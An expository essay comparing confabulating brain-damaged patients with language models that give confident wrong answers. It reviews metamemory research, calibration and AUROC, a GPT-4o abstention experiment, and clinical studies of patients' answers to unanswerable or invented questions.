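# Failure to answer "I don't know" in confabulating patients and in language models

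## What does it take to answer "I don't know"?

In neurology, confabulation is a false statement about memory or fact that someone makes without intending to deceive or knowing that it is false. Some people with brain damage confabulate when asked about something they cannot remember. Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often do something that looks similar. They give fluent, specific and false answers to questions on which they have no reliable information. In both cases, "I don't know" would have been a correct answer.

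Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, describes a man she calls Henry, whose memory is poor because of damage to the front of his brain. Henry says, correctly, that he is married and has four children. When someone asks how long he has been married, he answers "4 months", although he has been married for 30 years. The questioner then wonders how he could have four children after four months, and Henry says that they are adopted, although they are his biological children.

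In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 questions with four possible answers each. One was who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award, an engineering prize, in 2010. The options were Linus Pauling, Kazuo Tanaka, Golden Gate and the actual winner, Sugeno, so a model that picks Tanaka has made up a prizewinner. When GPT-4o had no way to decline, it chose a wrong answer 363 times. After the researchers added an option to decline, it still gave 134 wrong answers.

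Such replies could have two different causes. Perhaps nothing in Henry's brain marked "4 months" as doubtful, and he was as sure of it as of his own name. Or perhaps something did mark it as doubtful and he gave it anyway. The same two causes are possible in a model. The difference matters in practice because a missing warning signal has to be added, while an existing one has to be made to affect the reply.

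### Confabulation and its causes

Some definitions of confabulation include the failure to say "I don't know". Bortolotti quotes one by Coltheart and Turner, in which a person confabulates when they answer a question without knowing the answer, "rather than saying 'I don't know'", and without intending to deceive. StatPearls, an online medical reference, gives the example of a patient who names the wrong man when a doctor asks for the forty-fourth president of the United States. How often patients answer when they should decline is an empirical question that a definition cannot settle.

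Confabulation also takes forms that have little to do with questions. *Forms of confabulation* (Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes four types in all. Intrusions are words that a patient adds when recalling a list. Momentary confabulations, which many authors call provoked, are false replies to questions, like Henry's. In behaviourally spontaneous confabulation, patients act on a false idea and are disoriented, typically about the date, the place or why they are there. Fantastic confabulations are nonsensical. One man in the study insisted for weeks that he was a spy and that armed soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him.

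Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation disrupts a patient's life the most. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist, a patient at Schnider's clinic, who kept walking out of therapy sessions because she was sure that she worked there and had people to see. Such patients also confabulate in conversation, so a study of false answers to questions usually includes some of them.

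Two conditions recur in this literature. The first is Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe amnesia, mainly for new events, that follows long alcohol abuse and malnutrition that leaves the body short of thiamine (vitamin B1). The second is a ruptured aneurysm (a weak, bulging stretch of blood vessel) on the anterior communicating artery, a short vessel at the base of the brain beneath the frontal lobes. This artery had burst in the psychiatrist's case.

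The site of the damage is a better guide to how a patient will confabulate than the diagnosis. Of the 29 amnesic patients whom Nahum and colleagues examined, nine had suffered this rupture, and four of the nine acted on their confabulations. So did two of the three with Wernicke–Korsakoff syndrome, which covers both the disease and its acute first phase. The remaining patients had suffered a loss of oxygen to the brain, a stroke, a head injury or some rarer condition. According to Schnider, every known patient with a circumscribed lesion who acted on confabulations had damage to the posterior medial orbitofrontal cortex, the rear inner part of the cortex above the eye sockets, or to regions directly connected with it.

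### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The program then picks either the most probable token or one drawn at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the computation. It produces "I don't know" in the same way as any other answer. The procedure has no separate step that checks whether the model has the fact in question. Training may still have produced something inside the model that performs this check, but only measurement can show whether it has.

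Researchers can measure a language model's confidence in several ways. Kumaran and colleagues recorded the probability that GPT-4o assigned to the number of its chosen option. They also showed the model its own answer in a separate pass and had it pick one of ten grades of certainty, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". Researchers can also train a probe, a simple classifier, to read information from the model's internal activity. Fewer measures are available for patients, and most studies rely on ratings, predictions and the person's behavior.

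### From a candidate answer to a reply

Psychologists had worked out the steps between a question and a reply well before language models existed. *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides the mind's work into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which keeps a running model of how the remembering is going. Monitoring is the flow of information up to the meta-level, and control is the meta-level's influence on the object level, such as starting, continuing or ending a search. The paper compares monitoring to listening through a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. The two are logically independent, and the paper sketches a "spylike" mechanism that has information about the system but no influence on it, which would be an extreme case of an unused signal.

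Metamemory is what a person knows and judges about their own memory. The classic evidence that these judgements are informative came from Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*. *The neural basis of metacognitive ability* (Fleming and Dolan, 2012) describes the procedure. Participants try to answer general-knowledge questions. For each answer they cannot recall, they predict whether they would recognise it in a list of alternatives, and then they see the list. This prediction is the feeling of knowing. In two experiments, with 22 and 16 people, Hart found that the predictions were fairly accurate. People can evidently judge something about a memory that they cannot retrieve, which Nelson and Narens recall finding paradoxical.

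The feeling of knowing applies when no answer comes to mind. In Nelson and Narens's account, a person keeps searching memory as long as the feeling is strong enough and the search seems worth the effort, then gives up. When asked whether they could recall something, people can even answer "no" in less time than a search of memory would take. Henry's problem was different, because a candidate answer did come to mind and the step that should have stopped it failed.

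Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, modelled how people decide whether to give an answer or withhold it. The person first retrieves a best candidate from memory. Monitoring assigns it a probability of being right, and control compares that probability with a report criterion. The person gives the answer if the probability reaches the criterion and withholds it otherwise. This process can fail in three independent ways. The probabilities may not distinguish right candidates from wrong ones, the decision may not follow the probabilities, or the criterion may be too high or too low.

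The best criterion for answering depends on the stakes. Suppose a right answer earns *g*, a wrong one loses *c*, and declining earns nothing. An answer with probability *p* of being right earns *pg* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(*g* + *c*), so this is the best criterion. It is 0.5 when the gain and loss are equal, and 0.91 when an error loses ten times what a right answer earns. If errors lose nothing, as on many tests used to grade language models, the criterion is zero and every guess is worth making.

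To see whether people behave like this, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and rate the chance that each answer was right. The second time, they could skip questions, and one group gained a shekel for each right answer and lost a shekel for each wrong one. The other group lost ten shekels for each wrong answer.

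Students who had to recall the answers unaided got 46.7 per cent right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, the equal-stakes group got 76.4 per cent of its answers right, and the heavy-penalty group 88.1 per cent. But students also withheld some right answers, and in the equal-stakes group right answers fell to 38.0 per cent of all questions. The model's rule matched 92 per cent of the decisions to answer or skip. The estimated criterion averaged 0.61 with equal stakes and 0.84 with the heavy penalty, so the students adjusted it in the right direction, but by less than the payoffs warranted.

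Their second experiment disrupted only the monitoring. Thirty students answered a mixture of ordinary questions and deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, for which many people confidently say Sydney. The researchers measured how well confidence tracked correctness with a correlation called gamma, which is 1 when every right answer gets more confidence than every wrong one and 0 when there is no relation. It was 0.90 for the ordinary questions and 0.26 for the deceptive ones. Yet the students still relied on their confidence when deciding whether to answer. The gamma between confidence and that decision was 0.95 for the ordinary questions and 0.88 for the deceptive ones, with nearly the same criterion. Healthy people, then, will state falsehoods in good faith when their confidence stops tracking correctness, even if their control is intact. Something similar may be true of confabulating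 patients, whose false memories come with a strong feeling of rightness.

The criterion can also shift while memory stays the same. Nelson and Narens report that marijuana makes people give more wrong answers without changing how many they recall correctly. On Mount Everest, they found that people gave fewer wrong answers at high altitude, again with no change in correct recall.

### Calibration and AUROC

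Someone's confidence can be accurate in two senses, and the difference matters a good deal for abstention, the act of declining to answer. One is calibration, which is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. When a well-calibrated person gives answers with 70 per cent confidence, 70 per cent of them are right. The usual score is the expected calibration error. Answers are grouped by confidence, and the score is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of right answers, weighted by group size. A score of zero means perfect calibration.

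The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and 1 means that it separates them completely. The AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values. Koriat and Goldsmith give the example of a person who assigns 0.41 to every right answer and 0.40 to every wrong one. This person is badly calibrated, but a criterion between the two values would catch every error.

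The separation is clear in models because researchers can adjust one property without changing the other. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o's raw probabilities were much too extreme. They corrected this with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax. The best constant was 4.1, which, with only two options, turns a confidence of 0.99 into about 0.75. The correction brought the calibration error to 0.046, but the AUROC stayed at 0.90 because dividing by a constant barely changes how the answers rank by confidence.

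### Telling a missing signal from an unused one

Two imaginary systems, A and B, each answer 100 questions, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, and never decline. System A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. System B gives each right answer a confidence of 0.9 and each wrong one 0.2.

A is better calibrated than B. It gives every answer a confidence of 0.6 and is right 60 times in 100, so its calibration error is zero. B's confidence is 0.1 too low on its right answers and 0.2 too high on its wrong ones, so its error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.14. But B has the higher AUROC. There are 2,400 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. A gives both answers the same confidence in every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5. B always gives the right answer higher confidence, so its AUROC is 1.

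With a report criterion of 0.5, A still gives all its answers, including the 40 wrong ones, while B withholds its 40 wrong answers and gives its 60 right ones. Raising the criterion to 0.7 does not help A, because it then withholds all its answers, including the 60 right ones. The criterion works for B because B already had a signal that distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones but was not using it, whereas A has no such signal.

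Before anyone imposed the criterion, the two had identical records, so counting false answers cannot show whether the signal is missing or unused. Counting abstentions cannot show this either. Fleming and Dolan point out that when an animal opts out of a task, it leaves no answer to score, so nobody can say whether it would have been wrong. The remedy, which Koriat and Goldsmith used, is to have the person or model answer every question, record a confidence for each answer, and then ask the same questions again with permission to decline.

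If the signal is missing, the AUROC in the forced round will be near 0.5, and withholding more answers in the free round will remove right answers at the same rate as wrong ones. If the signal is present but unused, the AUROC will be well above 0.5, yet the system will still give low-confidence answers. Raising the penalty for errors then helps to show why. If the system's criterion was just too low, it will start to withhold its least confident answers, as the students did. If its replies do not depend on its confidence, it will answer as before or decline at random.

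A poor AUROC may reflect the particular measure of confidence used rather than the absence of a signal. Nelson and Narens advise treating people's reports about their own minds as an imperfect instrument, like a telescope, whose distortions need to be mapped. A patient's spoken rating may miss a doubt that shows in how they act. In *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026), 20 models had to say after each answer whether they would keep or withdraw it, and whether they would bet on being right. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew its answer but still bet on it on 32.6 per cent of the items, while no other model did so on more than 0.6 per cent. Whether a researcher finds a signal in DeepSeek-R1 could therefore depend on which of the two questions they ask.

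GPT-4o completed both rounds, and its score when forced to answer happens to be almost the same as that of the Haifa students who took the multiple-choice version of their test.

| | Forced: right answers, % of all questions | Free: right answers, % of all questions | Free: right answers, % of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, multiple choice, equal stakes (Koriat and Goldsmith) | 63.5 | 47.3 | 84.4 |
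| GPT-4o, multiple choice (Kumaran and colleagues) | 63.7 | 30.0 | 69.1 |

GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the questions. It withheld more than half of its right answers, and the answers it did give were only slightly more reliable than before. A weak confidence signal cannot explain this if the AUROC of 0.90, measured on a separate set of 1,000 questions, also held here. With that AUROC, if GPT-4o had withheld the 566 answers in which it had least confidence, at least 81 per cent of the rest would have been right, however the confidence values were spread. GPT-4o did abstain more often as its confidence fell, with even odds at a confidence of about 77 per cent, but the change was gradual, so it often answered below that level or declined above it. By the test that separates A from B, GPT-4o is much nearer to B, because it had a good signal and used it only in part.

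The comparison with the students is loose. The students answered different questions, with five options instead of four, and could lose money. GPT-4o was only told to be careful and warned that some questions might have no correct option. Every question had one, but a model that acted on the warning would have been checking for faults in the questions as well as gaps in its own knowledge.

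## Do confabulating patients fail to say "I don't know"?

Most confabulating patients say "I don't know" to most questions whose answers nobody could have in memory. Several research groups have written such questions, which are a better test than asking for the president's name because "I don't know" is the only good reply. The typical patient in StatPearls names the wrong president instead of saying "I don't know", but this is weak evidence of a failure to say it. Most patients once knew the right name, and someone who gives a different one may have found it in memory and believed it.

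The gap-filling hypothesis, which holds that patients invent memories to fill gaps in their real ones, predicts the opposite. Nahum and colleagues trace it to the psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer, who proposed in 1901 that patients make false statements to avoid embarrassment in conversation. Pick suggested in 1921 that memory fills its gaps automatically and unconsciously, much as vision fills in the blind spot. Others thought that patients were trying to make illness and handicap look less bleak.

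Bonhoeffer's and Pick's versions of the hypothesis differ on whether patients notice the gaps in their memory. Bonhoeffer's version assumes that they notice a gap and answer anyway, since people feel embarrassed about a gap only if they notice it. In Pick's version, patients don't notice the gap because it has already been filled by the time an answer comes to mind. Both versions suggest that confabulating patients will answer questions about things of which they remember nothing.

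### Questions about things that do not exist

In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual still described confabulations as imaginary events that patients recite to fill gaps in memory. Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod (1996), in *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations*, found this idea plausible but wrote that nobody had formally explored it. The closest earlier attempt was a test of suggestibility by Mercer and colleagues in 1977. As Schnider and colleagues describe it, the examiner first asked very difficult questions, to which most healthy people would say "I don't know". In a second session the examiner repeated the questions that the patient had declined, falsely claiming that the patient had answered them last time but that the examiner had forgotten to write the answers down.

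Patients who confabulated more did not answer more of these repeated questions. The procedure also relied on patients saying "I don't know" in the first session, because only the questions they had declined to answer were repeated. But Mercer's group had to assume that the patients really did not know the answers. A patient who gave in to the examiner's lie may also have done so out of trust, without any particular urge to fill a gap.

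Schnider's group avoided both problems by asking about things that do not exist and putting no pressure on anyone to answer. Their 16 patients all had severe amnesia, and six had at some point acted on their confabulations. One of those six did not take the test, which left 15 patients to compare with 12 healthy people of similar age and education. The test had 30 questions about people, places and unusual words. Half were about real things, such as Prince Charles, Los Angeles and a gazelle. The other half were about invented things, for example "Who is Princess Lolita?", "Where is Premont?" and "What is a water-cove?" The examiner told the patients only that there would be a number of questions and to answer as well as they could.

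| Group | People tested | Fake questions answered, mean (of 15) | Range | People who answered none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | 12 | 0.8 | 0–3 | 6 |
| Patients who acted on confabulations | 5 | 3.2 | 0–8 | 2 |
| Other amnesic patients | 10 | 1.1 | 0–6 | 7 |

The differences between the groups were not significant (P = 0.50). Half of the healthy people answered at least one fake question, compared with six of the 15 patients.

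Three of the 15 patients gave 21 of the group's 27 answers to fake questions, and each of the three answered more than any healthy person did. The other 12 patients gave six answers between them, fewer than the 12 healthy people, who gave nine or ten. The published averages, medians and ranges imply each patient's score. The five patients who had acted on their confabulations must have answered 0, 0, 1, 7 and 8 fake questions. Among the other ten, seven answered none and the rest answered 2, 3 and 6.

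The severity of a patient's confabulation in daily life did not predict this score well. A 58-year-old woman whom the researchers ranked as the most severe case answered one of the 15 fake questions. She had walked into another patient's room and said it was her living room, and she had left a test session to watch her children playing on the terrace, though all her children were adults. A man who went to a doctor's office to telephone his friends about that afternoon's deer hunt answered none. But a 42-year-old woman with a brain injury from a road accident answered six, although she knew where she was and what the date was, and never confabulated in conversation.

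Schnider and colleagues concluded that an indiscriminate desire to fill gaps is not a common mechanism of confabulation. For most of their patients this is hard to dispute. But only five patients acted on their confabulations, which is too few to show that such patients decline to answer as readily as healthy people do. On average, these five answered four times as many fake questions as the healthy participants, and two of them answered about half of the fake questions. Two out of five is compatible with a true proportion anywhere from about 5 to 85 per cent.

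The study also did not count false replies to ordinary questions, the kind of confabulation that gap-filling is supposed to explain. The researchers noted who acted on confabulations and counted "provoked confabulations", by which they meant intrusions in the recall of word lists. These intrusions had almost no correlation with answers to fake questions (0.16).

### Fake questions and momentary confabulation

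Nahum and colleagues, a team that also included Schnider, filled this gap in 2012. They gave a similar set of 15 fake questions to 25 of their 29 amnesic patients, and only five patients answered any of them. Those five gave 15 answers in all, so the group declined 96 per cent of the questions. Three of the five had acted on their confabulations. Another was the man who believed he was a spy, the only patient in the study with fantastic confabulations.

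The team also measured momentary confabulation, using an early questionnaire by the neuropsychologist Gianfranco Dalla Barba. It covers the patient's own life, general knowledge and orientation in time and place, and healthy people normally complete it without confabulating. All 19 patients who took it confabulated at least once, and they did so 6.8 times on average. Some of the questions should be answered "I don't know". Confabulations on these were "extremely rare", and the researchers did not analyse them separately. Patients who gave false answers about their own lives therefore still declined questions that nobody could answer.

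Yet among the fifteen patients who completed both questionnaires, those who produced more momentary confabulations also tended to answer more fake questions, with a correlation of 0.69. Intrusions were again unrelated to answers to fake questions. The newer result therefore does not contradict that of 1996, but it limits the older conclusion that confabulation is unrelated to gap-filling to intrusions in word lists, since false replies to questions may involve it. Nahum and colleagues concluded that some momentary confabulations reflect a tendency, conscious or not, to fill gaps in memory.

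The correlation between momentary confabulations and fake questions answered depends heavily on the spy. He had the highest score on both measures, with 21 momentary confabulations and five fake questions answered, and a single extreme case can create a correlation in such a small group. The individual scores listed in the paper give a correlation of 0.69 for all 15 patients, as published, but 0.30 without him, which is not significant with 14 patients.

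Some of the association may still be real. The three patients with the most momentary confabulations (21, 15 and 12) all answered at least one fake question, and only one of the other 12 did. That pattern does not depend on the spy alone, although nobody predicted it and it involves very few people. The link is also loose for individual patients. Two patients confabulated seven times each on the ordinary questionnaire and answered no fake questions, while a man who confabulated only twice answered three.

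A correlation between momentary confabulation and answers to fake questions would not prove that patients want to fill gaps, either. Both were more frequent in patients who did badly on the Trail Making Test, which measures, among other things, how well someone can switch between tasks. The extra time that switching took explained 70 per cent of the variation in momentary confabulation and 46 per cent of the variation in answers to fake questions. The spy was very slow on this test too, so his results probably account for part of these figures. A patient with damaged control over thought might give both kinds of false answer without wanting to cover up a gap. Nahum and colleagues suggest that poor monitoring of what patients retrieve from memory could make gap-filling easier.

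Researchers still disagree about whether the hypothesis explains any confabulations. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, regard it as disconfirmed because patients do not confabulate when a gap in their memory is certain. Schnider accepts it for some momentary confabulations but rejects it for patients who act on their confabulations. He attributes those cases to a failure of reality filtering, the process that keeps thoughts consistent with present reality. The data fit Schnider's narrower position better than a complete rejection, since a few patients do answer many fake questions. Even these patients are selective, though, as no patient in either study answered more than eight of the 15.

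Invented names, which researchers now also use to test language models, have a weakness as a test of patients. A patient may decline to answer a question about "Premont" simply because the name feels unfamiliar. A question about yesterday contains only familiar words, so it doesn't give patients this clue that they don't know the answer.

### The Confabulation Battery

The questions in Dalla Barba's Confabulation Battery are closer to those that cause trouble in daily life. The battery has 165 questions, 15 in each of 11 categories. Some are about the patient: basic facts such as age and number of children, particular past events, the current time and place, and plans. Others cover word meanings, recent news, events between 1940 and 1990, earlier history, and what may happen in the world over the next ten years.

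The last two categories hold 30 questions that healthy people should answer with "I don't know". Half are about general knowledge, such as "What did Marilyn Monroe's father do?" The other half are about the patient's own past, such as "Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?" Both questions have true answers, but "I don't know" is the right reply because hardly anyone could have retained the information. A person has to judge this without a strange name as a clue.

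Scoring the battery requires some judgement, because raters must separate confabulations from ordinary mistakes. A wrong year counts as a confabulation only if it is more than five years out, and a wrong time of day only if more than four hours out. For most other questions, raters look for a major discrepancy between the reply and the truth. A reply about the future can also count. One patient, who was in hospital and used a wheelchair, said he was going to work when an examiner asked about his plans for the next day.

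Dalla Barba, Brazzarola and colleagues (2016), in *A longitudinal study of confabulation*, gave the battery to 13 patients with severe confabulation twice, about a year apart. Strokes, haemorrhages, head injuries and other conditions had caused their amnesia at least two months before the first session. The patients confabulated 471 times in the first session and 396 times in the second, or on about 22 and 18 per cent of all questions. The drop was not statistically significant.

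Patients confabulated most about particular events in their own past, and they also answered these questions correctly least often. They did best on basic facts about themselves. Although they confabulated severely about their own lives, their scores on the 30 questions where the right answer was "I don't know" were not significantly lower than their scores on those basic facts.

The scoring somewhat overstates how well patients did on these 30 questions, because "I don't know" counts as correct here and as a failure almost everywhere else. A patient who gave that answer to all 165 questions would get full marks on the 30 and next to nothing on the rest, so amnesia by itself raises the score. Counting confabulations is fairer, because saying "I don't know" never adds to the count. By this measure, patients again did worse on ordinary questions about the past than on the "I don't know" questions.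 They confabulated even less when they defined words, gave the time and place, or predicted world events.

The 13 healthy people in the study scored higher than the patients in every category, including both kinds of "I don't know" question, and confabulated only occasionally. So the textbook description is right that patients sometimes answer when they should decline, but wrong to present this as their usual response.

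### Patients who answer anyway

A few patients do behave as the textbook description predicts. *Do you remember what you did on March 13, 1985?* (Dalla Barba, 2009) describes LM, a patient with Korsakoff's syndrome who consistently confabulated answers to such questions, even when asked what LM had been wearing on the first day of summer in 1979. The paper calls this confabulatory hypermnesia, meaning a false abundance of memory. It also describes the tendency as unusual, and notes that confabulating patients, like healthy people, most often answer such questions with "I don't know".

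Neither the site of LM's brain damage nor any more basic cognitive deficit accounted for the difference. Dalla Barba proposed that LM had an expanded sense of personal time, which extended beyond the limits of date and detail that other people respect. This restates what LM did in more general terms but does not explain why LM lost those limits when most patients with Korsakoff's syndrome keep them.

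M.L., a 55-year-old woman with an aneurysm at the front of her brain, failed more broadly. Jarrett (2008), in *Are brain damaged people who confabulate even trying to remember?*, summarises a study in which Gian Zannino and colleagues compared her with five healthy people and two patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate. Asked about her last journey by ship, M.L. said she had boarded in Lyons, an inland city, and sailed to Great Britain and around it. Asked what the poet Baudelaire's sister did for a living, she replied "tailor". The healthy people said they did not know. M.L. confabulated as much on impossible questions as on easy ones, and nobody else in the study showed this pattern.

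Zannino's group doubted that M.L. was trying to remember at all. She also made mistakes on tasks that did not require memory of events. She added features when copying a simple line drawing, and gave the origins of words when asked to define them. The group proposed that her brain often failed to select the right mental process for a task, so she replied without searching her memory. A failed search can tell people that they do not know something, so if M.L. did not search, she may have had no such warning.

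Two of Kopelman's patients show a more limited failure. In Kopelman (2023), *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, C, a 61-year-old man seen in the early 2000s, thought that it was 1976 and that he was 42. He attributed his brother's long absence to emigration, although his brother visited him every week. AB, whom Kopelman had studied some years earlier, was a heavy drinker with the same syndrome. She also had an undiagnosed cancer, which probably made her confabulation more florid and persistent.

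Both took an English version of the Confabulation Battery. Kopelman compared them with two healthy people and two brain-damaged patients whom he classes as non-confabulating. Patient E had frontal lobe damage and patient D had temporal lobe damage. The table gives the number of confabulations in four of the categories.

| Type of question | C | AB | E (frontal damage) | D (temporal damage) | Healthy people, mean |
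|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Events in own past | 11 | 15.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know" questions, own past | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| General knowledge | 2 | 7.8 | 0 | 1 | 5.0 |
| "I don't know" questions, general knowledge | 1 | 1.3 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 |

Ordinary questions about the past again produced the most confabulations, roughly twice as many as "I don't know" questions about the past. On ordinary general knowledge questions, AB gave more false answers than the healthy people, and C gave fewer. Neither patient gave more false answers than the healthy people to "I don't know" questions about general knowledge. C said that Marilyn Monroe's father had been a chauffeur, but the healthy people averaged twice as many false answers to questions like that as he gave.

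E is an awkward case because this patient produced no confabulations about ordinary past events, yet answered as many "I don't know" questions about the past as C did. Perhaps frontal damage can make patients less able to say "I don't know" even when it doesn't cause them to recall false events, but one patient is not enough to establish that. The comparison group is also tiny, and the figures are not directly comparable with those from other studies. AB's 15.3 is more than the 15 questions in each category of the standard battery, so the English version must have had a different number. Dalla Barba published instructions and results from healthy French and Italian participants in *The confabulation battery* (2018), partly because researchers around the world were using the battery in different ways.

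### Which questions, and which patients

Questions about particular events in a patient's own life most reliably cause the failure to say "I don't know". In the study by Dalla Barba and colleagues, the most common type of confabulation, 37 per cent of the total in the first session, was a habit that the patient mistook for a specific event. For example, a patient who has spent weeks in hospital says that he went to work yesterday, or had dinner at home as usual. This suggests that he does not have to invent an answer, because the question brings a familiar routine to mind and he mistakes it for what he did yesterday.

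Neither "March 13, 1985" nor "Premont" brings anything in particular to mind. In terms of Koriat and Goldsmith's model, most patients seem able to withhold an answer when no candidate comes to mind, but fail to do so when a plausible one does. C's reply to one of the "I don't know" questions fits this pattern. He said he had been working as an aircraft technician the year before, which was false but had been true 30 years earlier.

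The patients' consistency over time supports the same explanation. A year after the first session, Dalla Barba's group found that patients confabulated again on 45 per cent of the questions on which they had confabulated before. In 73 per cent of these repeats, the reply was of the same kind as the first time. Patients who invented a new answer whenever they could not remember would probably vary more. But this explanation of why patients confabulate on some questions and say "I don't know" to others is an inference, because none of these researchers recorded whether anything had come to mind before a patient said "I don't know". It also does not explain M.L.'s case, since M.L. is very unlikely to have had a memory of Baudelaire's sister to misplace.

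Patients who act on their confabulations are somewhat more likely to answer fake, unanswerable questions. Schnider's group put such questions to 12 of these patients, five in a 1996 study and seven in a 2012 study. The patients answered 23 of 180 questions (13 per cent), while the 12 healthy people in the 1996 study answered about 5 per cent of 180. But two patients gave 15 of the 23 answers, and six gave none.

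The failure is therefore concentrated in a few individuals, and no diagnosis or type of confabulation identifies them. LM and C both had Korsakoff's syndrome, but LM answered fake questions consistently and C only some of the time. Among the patients with a ruptured aneurysm on the anterior communicating artery, the woman who mistook the ward for her home answered only one fake question. Judging by the three highest scorers in 2012, very heavy momentary confabulation may be the best warning sign. But a patient can fail without it. The woman injured in the road accident never confabulated in conversation, yet she told the examiner about six things that do not exist.

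## Can these patients judge what they know, and do they act on the judgement?

Patients who confabulate are poor at judging which of their answers are right, and those who are still confabulating also make poor use of the judgements they can form. Most of the evidence for both claims comes from *Memory, decision-making, and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmpfc)* (Hebscher, Barkan-Abramski and colleagues, 2016). Earlier research on metamemory after brain damage mostly tested people with amnesia or frontal lobe injuries, without selecting them for confabulation. Much of it also measured the feeling of knowing, which is about answers a person cannot recall, whereas a confabulating patient has usually come up with an answer.

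### Scoring a feeling of knowing

Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) illustrate Hart's test with the question "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" People who cannot recall the answer predict whether they would recognise it, and then choose from Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Recognition is a good check on the prediction because it is usually a more sensitive test of memory than recall. Someone who cannot recall Jupiter but retains some trace of the fact is more likely to pick it from the list than someone who retains none.

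The score depends on how well the predictions match the results. Suppose that someone fails to recall 20 answers, and that the predictions and the recognition test come out like this:

| Prediction | Recognised | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| "I would recognise it" | 8 | 2 |
| "I would not recognise it" | 5 | 5 |

A common score is gamma, the correlation that Koriat and Goldsmith used for confidence. To compute it, a researcher pairs every recognised answer with every missed one. In 8 × 5 = 40 pairs, the person had expected to recognise only the answer they did recognise. In 5 × 2 = 10 pairs, the predictions were the wrong way round. Gamma ignores the remaining pairs, in which both predictions were the same, so its value is (40 − 10)/(40 + 10) = 0.6. The AUROC counts each of those ties as half a correct pair and comes to 0.66.

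Guessing makes the score less exact. With four options, a blind guess has a one in four chance of being right, so some of the five answers in the lower left cell may be lucky guesses. Even so, healthy people's predictions are better than chance but far from perfect, which Koriat (1993) calls the standard finding.

Amnesia also makes metamemory harder to measure. Fleming and Dolan point out that people who do better at a task generally also judge their own performance more accurately. A patient may therefore get a low metamemory score just because their memory is poor, so a fair test needs a comparison group whose memory is equally poor. Individual scores can also be unreliable. Fleming and Dolan found surprisingly weak evidence that metamemory accuracy is a stable trait, and suggest that measurement problems may be part of the reason. In one visual task with hundreds of trials, the accuracy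 of people's self-judgements in one half of the trials correlated at 0.69 with their accuracy in the other half, but few patients could sit through a memory test that long.

### Korsakoff's syndrome and frontal damage

In 1986, Shimamura and Squire compared patients with Korsakoff's syndrome to other amnesic patients. The two groups recognised equally many answers, but the Korsakoff patients' feelings of knowing were less accurate, as Fleming and Dolan report in their review. Poor memory therefore could not explain the difference.

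Besides amnesia, Korsakoff's syndrome involves severe loss of tissue in the orbitofrontal cortex and in the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. The frontal loss was another obvious possible explanation, and researchers could test it in people who had frontal damage without amnesia. Janowsky, Shimamura and Squire did so in 1989, and Souchay and colleagues in 2000. According to *Feeling of knowing in episodic memory*, a brain-imaging paper that summarises their results, both groups of patients had inaccurate feelings of knowing after a long delay.

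The same paper cites three studies in which damage to the temporal lobes did not appear to affect the accuracy of the feeling of knowing, although these lobes contain the hippocampus, which people need to form new memories. *Domain-specific impairment in metacognitive accuracy following anterior prefrontal lesions* found a similar result for confidence after an answer. Its patients with temporal lobe lesions recalled less than healthy people after a delay. But they did about as well on a recognition test, and their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as accurately. People can evidently have a bad memory and still know when it has failed them, which they need to know to say "I don't know".

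The early studies could not narrow down the location within the frontal lobes. *Metamemory experiments in neurological populations*, a review by Pannu and Kaszniak, found that the accuracy of patients' metamemory correlated strongly with measures of how intact their frontal lobes were. In 2004, Schnyer and colleagues compared the outlines of their patients' lesions and traced the inaccurate feelings of knowing to the right ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), the lower inner part of the frontal lobe. These patients also remembered less than healthy people, but Fleming and Dolan note that this did not account for the inaccuracy.

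The same patients predicted poorly whether they would recognise an answer they could not recall, but their confidence judgements after answering were as accurate as those of healthy people. In 2008 Modirrousta and Fellows found the same combination in patients with damage to the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, which lies higher up on the inner surface of the brain. Their patients recognised answers as well as the healthy comparison group did, so weaker memory is even less likely to explain the result.

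Pannu and colleagues found roughly the opposite. In their patients, poor confidence judgements were mainly associated with damage to the lateral frontal cortex, on the outer side of the brain. Rounis and colleagues found similar evidence in healthy volunteers when they used magnetic pulses to briefly disrupt the upper part of the lateral prefrontal cortex. The volunteers performed a visual task as well as before, but their judgements of how well they had seen matched their performance less closely. Fleming and Dolan concluded from such results that predictions depend on the inner part of the prefrontal cortex and confidence after an answer depends on the outer part.

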